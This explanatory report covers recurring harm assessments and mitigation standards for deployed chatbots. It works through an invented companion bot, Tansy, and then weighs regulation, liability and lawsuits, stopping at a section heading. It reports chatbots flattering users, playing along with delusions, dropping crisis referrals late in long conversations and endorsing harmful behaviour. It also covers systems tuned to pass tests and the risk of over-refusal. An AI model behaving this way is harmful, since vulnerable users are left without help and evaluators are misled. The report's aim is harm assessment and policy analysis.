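# Recurring harm assessment and mitigation standards for deployed chatbots

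## What a recurring harm assessment is and how one is done

A recurring harm assessment is a repeated, documented check of whether a chatbot already in public use is hurting its users, along with the steps then taken to reduce the harm. The chatbot may be a general assistant such as ChatGPT or a companion product such as Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters. In most schemes the operator, which is the company that makes the chatbot available to users, carries out the assessment, and an outside body may then check it.

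The method comes from product safety, where manufacturers have long worked through the hazards of their goods in a set order, but applying it to chatbots is new. About half of American adults and 64 percent of American teenagers use chatbots, according to Pew surveys cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Sixteen US states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, mainly to address emotional dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking.

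### Why a test before release is not enough

Operators test models before release, but these tests cover only one version of the system, in usually short conversations that the testers thought of.

The most obvious problem is establishing which version of a chatbot an assessment covers. Operators change chatbots constantly. They replace the model, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), adjust the filters that screen messages, and change which model answers which request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. One product name, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

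Such changes can reverse a result. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) graded ChatGPT's replies in 20-turn conversations with a language model playing a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Part of the study used the API, which lets software send messages to the model. The study compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5 with those of an earlier benchmark that had used the same opening prompts in August. In August, harmful behaviour, such as flattery and playing along with delusions, outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour led by a similar margin. The older GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in testing method is unlikely to explain the change. Updates can also make behaviour worse. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update.

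Testers also differ from users. An operator encounters people in a manic episode, or fourteen-year-olds who have given a false age, only after release. A chatbot can behave differently in its app than through the API, where most automated testing takes place. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API.

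The length of use also matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to warmer or colder versions of an AI and had them talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, people with the warmer versions reported a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and a month later the researchers found no reliable difference between the warmer and colder versions. A one-session test of the warmer model would therefore have missed the effect on people's wish for AI companionship. The odds that participants chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end were also about twice as high after a month of use as after one conversation, though people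 were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so part of that gap may reflect who took part.

The chatbot's behavior can also change over time. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) tracked companion chatbots' replies over four weeks and found that they gradually probed less. Changes in the kinds of things users brought up did not explain the decline, although users may have disclosed more deeply within each kind. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) makes the clinical point that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, whereas multi-turn tests usually use five turns. Morrin would keep the short tests for acute hazards and add longer ones.

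### Hazard, harm, risk and what remains

The basic terms come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that explains to drafting committees how to address safety. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a definition also used by OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator. Harm is injury or damage. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A mitigation is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm, and residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation.

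For a chatbot, a habit of agreeing with everything the user says is a hazard. A user who stops taking medication after weeks of such agreement and ends up in hospital has suffered harm. The distinction matters because hazards are far easier to count. An operator can search its logs and quickly find thousands of flattering replies without learning whether anyone was worse off. JCOTS list several design features that count as hazards: flattery, design that makes the system seem human, devices for prolonging conversation, and weak ways of ending one. They also report little evidence yet that such features cause harm across the whole population of users.

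ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Under this definition some risk always remains, and the assessor has to say how much and whether it is tolerable.

### One cycle, from scope to publication

Tansy is an invented companion chatbot, and all figures about it here are also invented. It has 2 million monthly users, including 200,000 aged 13 to 17. It remembers earlier conversations, and its operator releases a new version every three weeks.

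Tansy's operator goes through a cycle that follows the order in ISO/IEC's guide, with some detail from Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024). Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote that guidance for social media and search services, and it covers only illegal content, but the procedure works well enough for chatbots.

The operator first decides which system, users and uses the assessment will cover. The system is everything people interact with in the app, including its memory and filters, not only the underlying model. ISO/IEC require attention to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that predictable human behaviour will produce. Some users will tell Tansy that they want to die, and the operator cannot exclude this from the scope just because it sells Tansy as light company for the evening. JCOTS similarly see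 no useful policy distinction between companion chatbots and general assistants that people happen to use for company.

The operator then considers user groups. ISO/IEC's guide singles out vulnerable consumers, who are at greater risk because of age, literacy, health or lack of access to safety information. For Tansy, these are teenagers, whom the operator can roughly identify, and people with a mental illness, most of whom it can't identify. The operator also adds the 60,000 people who talk to Tansy for more than two hours a day, whom it can find in its own data.

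The list of harms can start from a legal catalogue or from users' accounts. *Protecting people from illegal harms online* uses a legal catalogue and requires a separate judgement on each of 17 kinds of priority illegal content, including encouraging or assisting suicide. A fixed list makes companies' assessments comparable, but a legal one leaves out harms that break no law. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) includes harms that such a list would miss, sorting those experienced by users of AI companions into harms to the individual and harms concerning the relationship with the AI. The most frequent individual harm was unspecified negative emotion, with 37 instances, compared with 14 for anger. The most frequent relational harm was dependency, with 19. These are counts of instances, not rates, so they help to fill in a list but do not measure how common each harm is among users at large.

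Tansy's operator ends up with fourteen entries in its risk register, a table of each risk and what the operator has done about it. One entry concerns crisis referral, which means pointing a suicidal user to a helpline or other human help. The operator suspects that Tansy does this reliably early in a conversation but stops later on. Real systems have had the same weakness. According to Morrin, OpenAI published results in October 2025 from a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm, in which the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers as the conversation lengthened, while the October version was steadier. A model's overall referral rate may not reveal such a decline. In the chat app, Kirgis and colleagues found similar overall rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then fell, while GPT-5's rose towards the end.

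In its guidance, Ofcom expects every service to use core evidence, such as user complaints and data the company already holds. Enhanced evidence, such as product testing, expert advice and outside audit, is for cases where the core evidence is not enough to judge the risk accurately.

Conversation logs show what users actually say. Tansy's operator draws a random sample of 100,000 users, and reviewers find 150 who expressed suicidal thoughts during the month. That is a prevalence of 0.15 percent, or about 3,000 of Tansy's 2 million users. Half of them did so after the fortieth message of a conversation, so about 1,500 people a month are in the situation that worries the operator.

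Tests show how the chatbot behaves in situations the tester controls. The usual tool is a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a stated condition or history. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic body, describes one such test, VERA-MH, which simulates conversations with a user at risk of suicide. It scores whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, keeps a suitable tone and is clear about its own limits. Tansy's operator runs 200 long conversations this way, and Tansy gives no referral in 60 of them.

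Complaints are easy to collect and sometimes reveal a harm that nobody had listed. They come from people who noticed something wrong and had the energy to write, so they tend to miss people in crisis. Tansy's operator finds eleven relevant complaints in the past quarter, most of them from relatives.

Outcome studies follow the users themselves, which matters because, as Morrin points out, two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind. Morrin would ask users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their belief, and how strong the urge to continue is, and would then look at their sleep and behaviour. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a study done with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those who discussed personal or open-ended topics,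 preferences about where to seek emotional support shifted substantially. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. It links sustained companionship with an AI to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people, but the loss of nearly two thirds of the sample weakens the study. The delay is also a problem for a recurring assessment, because Tansy's operator would have shipped seventeen new versions in twelve months and the study would describe their combined effect.

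With the evidence in hand the operator rates the risk. ISO/IEC make the probability of harm depend on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. In the simplest version one multiplies:

people harmed per month = N × p × q

N is the number of people exposed, p is the share of them for whom the chatbot fails, and q is the share of those who then come to harm that a referral would have prevented. For Tansy, N is 1,500 and p is 60 out of 200, or 30 percent, so about 450 people a month express suicidal thoughts late in a conversation and receive no referral. The operator does not know q and cannot get it from its logs or tests. Many schemes therefore use grades instead. *Protecting people from illegal harms online* uses four (negligible, low, medium and high), which companies assign by judging likelihood and impact. Tansy's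 operator grades severity as high because the harm includes death, and it grades likelihood as high because there are about 450 failures a month.

ISO/IEC prescribe an order of priority for mitigations. Design changes come first because they tend to keep working. Guards and protective devices come second because even good ones can fail or people can get around them. Information for the user comes last because users may ignore it, and it must not replace the other two. Tansy's operator therefore retrains the model on long conversations and stops the memory from carrying despairing themes into the next conversation. As a guard, it adds a separate detector that checks each user message and displays a helpline number regardless of Tansy's reply. It also adds a notice that Tansy is not a clinician, but expects the notice to have little effect.

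It rejects the option of ending the conversation as soon as suicide comes up. ISO/IEC warn against measures that reduce one risk but create another intolerable one, and Morrin gives reasons to fear that an abrupt ending could do this. In psychotherapy, premature endings are associated with worse outcomes, and on crisis lines an unplanned disconnection can interrupt a caller's recovery. Morrin concedes that this evidence doesn't prove that a particular chatbot rule does damage, but it is reason enough to test an abrupt ending before relying on it.

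Re-testing has two parts. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing deployed language models, recommends running every update against a fixed set of test messages, which shows what has changed since last time, and against a fresh set, which guards against a system that has merely learned the old questions. For the fixed set it offers a simple measure of drift between two versions:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

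The function g records the type of outcome a version gives for message x, such as answering, declining or passing the user to a human, and D is the share of messages for which that type differs between versions. If Tansy's retrained version behaves differently on 70 of 1,000 messages, D is 7 percent. Someone can then read those 70 conversations to judge whether the changes are good, which D does not measure. D also misses cases where Tansy still answers but the answer has got worse, so the operator has to grade content separately.

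On 200 fresh long conversations the retrained Tansy, with its detector running, fails to give a referral in 12. The register entry now looks like this:

| Crisis referral in long conversations | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Tansy stops offering crisis help after about 40 messages | Same hazard, less frequent |
| Possible harm | Self-injury or death; delay in getting help | Unchanged |
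| Users exposed each month | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Failures in 200 test conversations | 60 (30 percent) | 12 (6 percent) |
| Estimated users without a referral each month | 450 | 90 |
| Severity | High | High |
| Likelihood | High | Medium |
| Mitigations | Helpline number in the settings menu | Retrained model; limited memory; separate detector; notice |

The severity grade stays the same because a helpline number does not make a suicide attempt less dangerous. The estimate of 90 people a month is uncertain. With 12 failures in 200 simulated conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 10 percent, or roughly 50 to 150 people a month. That range does not account for any differences between simulated and real conversations.

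Measurement cannot settle whether Tansy's result is acceptable. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society", and they let cost and feasibility count as well. If the operator had set a limit of 10 percent before the test, Tansy would pass, though only narrowly after allowing for sampling error. With a limit of 5 percent it would fail, and the operator would have to repeat the process, withdraw the memory feature, or close the service to the group most at risk. Published methods seldom supply a limit. CHAI reports no universal pass mark for most of its safety scores and tells developers to set their own threshold in advance. ISO/IEC also want the tolerable level reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes it affordable to reduce the risk further.

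The operator then records what it did and publishes some of it. Under Ofcom's guidance, every service must keep a record, and services in certain legal categories must also publish a summary of the findings, including the levels of risk. A chatbot's record has to identify the exact version tested, or nobody can tell later what the results apply to. But when Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that run both an API and a consumer chatbot, none disclosed which dated version of the model the chatbot was using at a given time.

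### What sets off the next assessment

The last step is to choose the trigger, the event that makes the next assessment due. It can be a date, a change to the product or an incident. Suppose Tansy's operator finishes an assessment on 1 January, and an update on 5 March introduces a fault that makes the chatbot discourage lonely users from seeing friends.

A yearly assessment would find the fault on the following 1 January, after almost ten months and fourteen further updates. Using a fixed date prevents disputes about whether an assessment is due. It also means that assessments can detect changes that no update caused, such as a surge of younger users. But when a product is updated every three weeks, a yearly assessment leaves most versions unassessed.

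A product-change trigger would catch the fault in March, before release, if the update counts as a big enough change. California's Adam's Law, a 2026 act on children and companion chatbots, refers to an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance", according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). An operator could in good faith consider the March update routine. Small changes also add up. If each of seventeen updates alters the outcome for 1 percent of test messages, none looks material, yet by December Tansy may behave differently on as many as 17 percent. Comparing each version with the last one that was fully assessed, rather than with its immediate predecessor, would reveal this cumulative change.

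Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing words like "material" with measurements and matching the response to the size of the change. A marked shift in capability or in what the system refuses would require a full re-evaluation. Drift in behaviour across a large set of test prompts would require the company to update its documentation. The company would also have to log and disclose any change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They concede that a company could tune its system to the test prompts while its behaviour on other prompts drifts. Rotating the test prompts would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

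An incident trigger starts an assessment only after someone has been hurt and someone else has noticed. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, a policy brief for the American Medical Informatics Association (Grando and Solomonides, 2026), uses a fictional patient, Nico, to illustrate how harm can go unnoticed. In the weeks after he leaves hospital, Nico makes a chatbot his main source of support and stops confiding in his therapist and family. The chatbot responds to his hopelessness with motivational phrases and raises no alert, and his care team cannot see the conversations. Tansy's March fault would be even harder to spot, since a user who sees friends less often has no single incident to report. Incident triggers are most useful for failures that no one foresaw, because they do not depend on anyone having listed the harm beforehand.

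Britain's rules combine two of these approaches. *Risk Assessments*, a note by the law firm Wiggin on the regime's second year, quotes Ofcom's reminder that companies should review their assessments at least yearly and must update them before any significant change. Adam's Law moved from one approach to the other in the legislature. The first version that CalMatters (2026) records called for a yearly assessment, and the last called for one before each new or substantially modified chatbot.

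An operator that releases a new version every three weeks cannot realistically do a full assessment each time, since an assessment that takes two months would be two versions out of date by the time it was published. The operator could instead run a short automatic re-test on every update, and a full assessment once a year or whenever drift from the last assessed version exceeds a set limit. After a serious incident, it would start a narrower inquiry immediately.

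### What a standard can demand, and who should set it

So far, Tansy's operator has made all the decisions itself. A mitigation standard limits those decisions by specifying which mitigations the operator must have or how much risk may remain. There are three kinds of mitigation standards.

A design standard requires or bans a feature. Adam's Law, for example, limits a child's continuous session with a companion chatbot to one hour by default. An inspector can check compliance in an afternoon. But the rule fixes the remedy in advance. If what Tansy says turns out to matter more than how long the sessions last, the operator can comply fully without reducing the harm.

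A performance standard requires a result and leaves the means to the operator. For Tansy, it might require a crisis referral in at least 95 percent of long test conversations in which the user expresses suicidal thoughts. The retrained version, at 94 percent, would just miss it. Such a standard targets the outcome most directly and still applies when the technology changes, but it needs a test that people trust and a threshold that someone is prepared to defend. It also gives operators a reason to train their chatbots specifically to pass the test.

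A management standard requires a process, such as the documented risk assessment that Adam's Law requires before release. It suits harms that nobody can yet measure well, because it makes the operator look for them and record what it finds. But an operator can follow every step and still set itself a lenient threshold for acceptable risk. The harm assessment cycle is a process of this sort, so it constrains the operator only if the decision about residual risk must also meet a design or performance standard or satisfy a sceptical outsider.

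People who accept all this still disagree about who should decide how much protection is enough. Some would leave it to the companies, which know their systems best and can change a safeguard within days. Others would give it to regulators, arguing that a business that earns money from long conversations should not also decide how much harm from them is tolerable. Co-regulation is a middle option in which the law sets duties, companies choose how to meet them, and an outside body checks the result. Both Adam's Law and the European Union's Digital Services Act take roughly this form.

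## The case for standards set by companies

Most people who favour company-set standards still want some law. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) asks Congress to require a setting on phones and computers that tells apps when the user is a child. Ambrose also supports laws that make chatbots refer suicidal children to crisis services. But Ambrose wants companies and parents, rather than legislators, to decide how agreeable a chatbot may be, what subjects it may discuss and how long a teenager may use it. Ambrose would also have the industry develop shared baseline standards, as it has for other products.

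The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and four other business groups took a similar position in an April letter on SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law. They welcomed the bill's general approach but opposed it unless amended. They wrote that companies already assess risks internally through processes that are "generally flexible and context dependent". They considered the bill's assessments too prescriptive, too tied to single products and too frequent.

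### Knowledge, speed and the cost of fixed rules

The argument starts from the fact that companies hold the information about how people use their chatbots. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users express suicidal intent in a given week. No outsider could have produced that number, because only OpenAI has the conversations. In its system card for GPT-5.1, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI explains that live measurements can pick up changes in how people use the chatbot, while its offline tests concentrate on conversations close to the worst case. A regulator without access to the conversations has to base its rules on test results and complaints.

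Operators also know how the parts of their product, such as memory and safeguards, depend on one another. The June 2026 version of SB 1119, as summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), would have required a child's conversations to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. This would protect privacy and might weaken a child's attachment to the chatbot. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and deleting the history could disable it. In an August letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2026) praised legislators for seeking to preserve "responsible uses of memory".

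Companies can act within weeks. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions on difficult test conversations. The score for handling self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and the score for sexual exploitation rose from 0.785 to 0.910. Kirgis and colleagues also found a large improvement over roughly the same period in tests conducted outside the company. The freedom to change models quickly also allowed OpenAI to release the flattering GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw in April 2025.

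Legislation moves more slowly. California's governor signed SB 243, the state's first companion-chatbot law, in October 2025, but companies do not have to start sending annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 2027. OpenAI had already moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. TechNet, a technology trade association, told the Assembly committee that the state had no evidence yet on whether SB 243 was working. It asked legislators to align SB 1119 with the existing law so that companies would not face duplicate or unclear standards. The Chamber's coalition overstates the delay when it dates all of SB 243 to 2027, since TechNet acknowledged that the law's rules on disclosure and self-harm were already in effect.

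Rules also differ from state to state. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much. Even within one state, a rule may have to fit very different products. TechNet objected that California's definition of a companion chatbot covers general assistants, so a daily time limit meant for companionship would also apply to a 17-year-old using one for schoolwork.

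Small companies have a separate complaint, because an audit costs much the same whether a chatbot has ten thousand users or ten million. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told the committee that yearly assessments and audits would burden its members disproportionately. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies point to Europe, where companies have spent millions of dollars on audits under the Digital Services Act. That law requires audits only of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so those costs are a poor guide to what a startup would pay.

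Ambrose's most serious worry is that rules could cut people off from help. If a law requires companies to prevent "harm" without defining it closely, a cautious company may block all conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, including the ones that help. Ambrose cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice. That figure shows how many could lose access to such advice, but not how many benefit from it, and Ambrose bases the prediction of overblocking on companies' incentives, not on observed cases. Operators can at least measure both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

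The argument is weaker on sycophancy. Ambrose cites research showing that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that legislators should leave the matter to user settings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reaches the opposite conclusion, citing a Stanford study that warned of "perverse incentives" because the harmful feature also keeps people engaged. If the committee is right, competition for users will not restrain companies on this point, and something else must.

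### What company standards consist of now

OpenAI has published the most detailed company standards. The first part is the Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. By August 2026, the rules for under-18s also forbade ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings.

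OpenAI supplements its rules with product features. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that users get automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. This version reminds teenagers to take breaks. Parents who link their accounts can block use at set hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. For users of any age, OpenAI has expanded access to crisis hotlines and sends some sensitive conversations to safer models.

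The system cards report test results. The Astra card covers six categories for under-18s: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. OpenAI says that these tests concentrate on hard cases and do not estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use. For its general safety tests, it chose cases that existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it tends to exaggerate the next model's improvement because the earlier models were already doing badly on those cases.

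OpenAI also takes outside advice. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces a panel of researchers in psychology, medicine and computing, some of whom had already helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. The panel only advises, and OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make."

Other companies have set different age rules. Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to Ambrose. Anthropic does not allow users under 18, and Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that it negotiated its way out of the California law on that ground. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Company rules are therefore also a patchwork, and parents can't vote on them. A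 15-year-old gets a special version from one company, needs a parent's permission to use another's AI characters, and isn't allowed to use a third's chatbot.

Shared standards would reduce the variation, but they are at an early stage. OpenAI has released its teen safety policies for other developers to use. Ambrose wants industry coalitions to agree on when a chatbot should disclose the risk of emotional dependence and when it should refer a self-harm case to a human. Nonnecke, Maloney and Llubani, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, want two US government bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to develop national benchmarks for the safety of minors. They expect published scores to set off "a race to the top among industry". Companies would no longer write the tests themselves, but they would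 still choose their own methods for keeping minors safe.

### Liability as the discipline

If the law does not tell companies how safe to be, liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, is the main thing that can make carelessness expensive. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains when liability works better than rules made in advance. One argument for liability is that companies often know more than regulators about the risks of their products and the cost of reducing them, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use that knowledge. Another is that lawsuits cost money only when harm occurs, whereas regulators have to supervise everyone. But a company may be unable to pay for the full harm, and victims may never sue because the harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace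 to its source.

A simplified version of the argument fits on one line. A company that cares only about money adopts a safeguard if

c < s × r × min(H, A)

Here c is the cost of the safeguard, r is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and H is the size of the harm in money. The chance that victims sue and win if the harm occurs is s, and the most the company can pay is A. Society as a whole gains from the safeguard whenever c is less than r × H.

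Suppose Tansy's operator could spend $4 million on a safeguard that cuts the probability of a $200 million harm from 5 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard prevents $8 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. An operator that is certain to be sued successfully and able to pay will buy it. If victims succeed only one time in four, the safeguard saves the operator only $2 million in expected damages, so the operator will not buy it. The same is true if victims always succeed but the operator has only $50 million.

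Lawsuits can also produce standards. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most owners did not supply radios. A court could similarly hold a chatbot operator liable for lacking a crisis detector that its rivals had shown to be practical. One company's published safeguards would then raise the standard for the rest.

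The position of the Chamber's coalition fits poorly with this theory. The coalition warns that publishing risk assessments would make companies less candid, because plaintiffs would use them. But American plaintiffs can usually demand relevant internal documents once a suit is under way, so much of that fear comes from liability itself. Ambrose's worry about overblocking also rests on fear of lawsuits. The coalition also objects to punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. One can consistently favour ordinary liability and oppose punitive damages, but they have a purpose in Shavell's framework. If only one victim in four recovers anything, damages of four times the harm restore the operator's incentive to prevent it, provided that the operator can pay.

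### The suits so far

The best-known suits concern deaths. The family of Adam Raine, the California teenager for whom Adam's Law is named, alleges that ChatGPT coached him before he took his own life in 2025. Responding to a wrongful-death suit over an American teenager, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. OpenAI reports in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a court has combined several such cases into one California proceeding, and it asks readers to reserve judgment until the facts emerge.

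An earlier suit went further. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. The judge rejected the company's free-speech defence and let the case proceed as a product liability claim, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts. That ruling helps later plaintiffs get into court, but the parties then settled, so no court decided whether the product was defective or caused the death. Settlements compensate families but don't establish what the company should have done, so they give other companies no standard to follow.

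In cases like these, a suit is more likely than one might expect from Shavell's argument, because a death is a definite event and the conversation log may preserve what the chatbot wrote. Slow harms are less likely to lead to a suit. The users whom Tansy's March update discouraged from seeing friends would probably not know that they had a claim, and few lawyers would take a case about one person's loneliness.

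State attorneys general can fill part of this gap because they do not need an individual victim to come forward. In May 2026, Pennsylvania announced a suit against Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot had falsely presented itself as a licensed mental-health professional. Florida sued OpenAI in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight more states sued the company on 14 October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages. The states' claims remain allegations, but suits like these let a state try to enforce a company's safety claims as promises. This makes voluntary standards more binding, though it may also lead companies to promise less.

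It is hard to tell whether the suits have changed how companies behave. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raine family sued, and the timing suggests it acted under pressure. But the company says it had begun consulting experts informally while developing the controls, and it is unclear how much of that work came before the suit.

Character.AI illustrates the problem of a company that cannot pay claims against it. Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced suits over the deaths of minors, but this does not show that the suits caused the bankruptcy. In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval,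 and that the service would keep running. People with unresolved claims against a bankrupt company generally have to share what is left with its other creditors, and buyers in such sales often take the business free of old claims. Depending on the court's order, the new owner could run the chatbot without being liable for those claims.

Shavell's argument therefore implies that liability may discipline a large company that expects to survive long enough to pay damages, but is a much weaker check on a startup with little money. Startups are also the companies for which the industry most wants relief from audits and assessments.

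### Companies that want the law

Not all companies share the view of the business groups that speak for them. In its letter of 28 August 2026, OpenAI "strongly" supported SB 1119, including the bill's independent audits and its requirement to address risks before offering a product to young people. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* lists the bill among four in California that OpenAI backed, including one setting standards for AI auditors. Forlini notes that a year earlier OpenAI had argued that state-by-state regulation would cause confusion and had signalled support for a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

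OpenAI had practical reasons to change course. In its letter, it presents the bill as building on protections that ChatGPT already has, so complying may cost OpenAI less than it costs a competitor starting from nothing. OpenAI also helped shape the text, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, according to an OpenAI spokesperson whom Forlini quotes. Days before the final vote, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, according to Gizmodo, which found it unclear whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was involved. The amendment shifted some of the responsibility for holding companies to account from families who sue to auditors and public prosecutors.

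## The case for standards set by regulators

OpenAI and its rivals helped shape Adam's Law. Supporters of a stricter New York law on children and chatbots saw it as one of its merits that the industry had not written it. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, credited the New York text to lawmakers, the state's attorney general and "advocates who put kids first".

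Supporters of standards set by regulators argue that operators selling subscriptions or advertising generally earn more when people come back often. *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill parallel to SB 1119, describes the Stanford study that linked sycophancy to engagement. In the study, AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people's answers did. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. An operator that judges its updates by how many users return would tend to keep the sycophancy that caused these effects.

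Users cannot easily correct this because they see only their own conversations and cannot know how a chatbot would respond to a crisis they have not yet had. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Congress's auditor, also says that when developers refer to therapeutic methods, they can mislead people into thinking a chatbot offers care comparable to a professional's.

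A careful company may also lose customers to a careless one. Suppose Tansy has a single rival and each earns $10 million a month. If Tansy alone makes its chatbot less flattering, it earns $7 million and the rival earns $13 million. If both do, each earns $9.5 million. Each company earns more by continuing to flatter, whatever the other does, so neither changes. A rule that binds both would cost each $0.5 million a month, while acting alone would cost $3 million. The argument is weaker if parents choose chatbots for their safety, or if users can move to a service outside the regulator's reach.

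Supporters also care about who is held accountable for a bad decision. Voters can remove an attorney general and courts can overturn a regulation, but OpenAI's expert council can only advise.

### Groups that wanted more

Several child-safety groups thought California's 2026 bills were too weak. In 2025 the legislature had passed AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other behaviours, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The 2026 bill AB 2023 instead let operators offer such a chatbot to children, but required them to assess the risks and take reasonable measures against them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that the Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego, said the bill did not go far enough. Children Now, Encode and Parents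 Rise supported it but urged legislators to strengthen it.

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman argues that AI "must be treated like any health care intervention", with checks for suicide, AI-provoked psychosis and worsening symptoms. The American Psychological Association has called for stronger evidence before and after sale, and for a public list of the mental-health tools regulators have cleared. In *AI chatbots and mental health*, the American Medical Association asks Congress to stop chatbots from posing as licensed clinicians.

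Regulators can respond by banning features, setting age limits, requiring approval before sale or making companies report serious incidents. The three most developed regimes combine these differently:

| Regime | Who writes the rule | Kind of standard | What a company must show | When it must show it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's S9051 | The legislature; the attorney general can add detail | Design standard: banned features for under-18s | That a user is an adult, before offering a banned feature | No set date; the attorney general can sue at any time |
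| US medical-device rules | Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Mainly performance: approval before sale | That the product is safe and effective for its stated medical use | After a significant change, unless an approved plan covers it |
| China's interim measures | The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies | Management standard, with content limits for minors | A safety assessment, filed before launch | On reaching a set number of users |

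### New York's banned features

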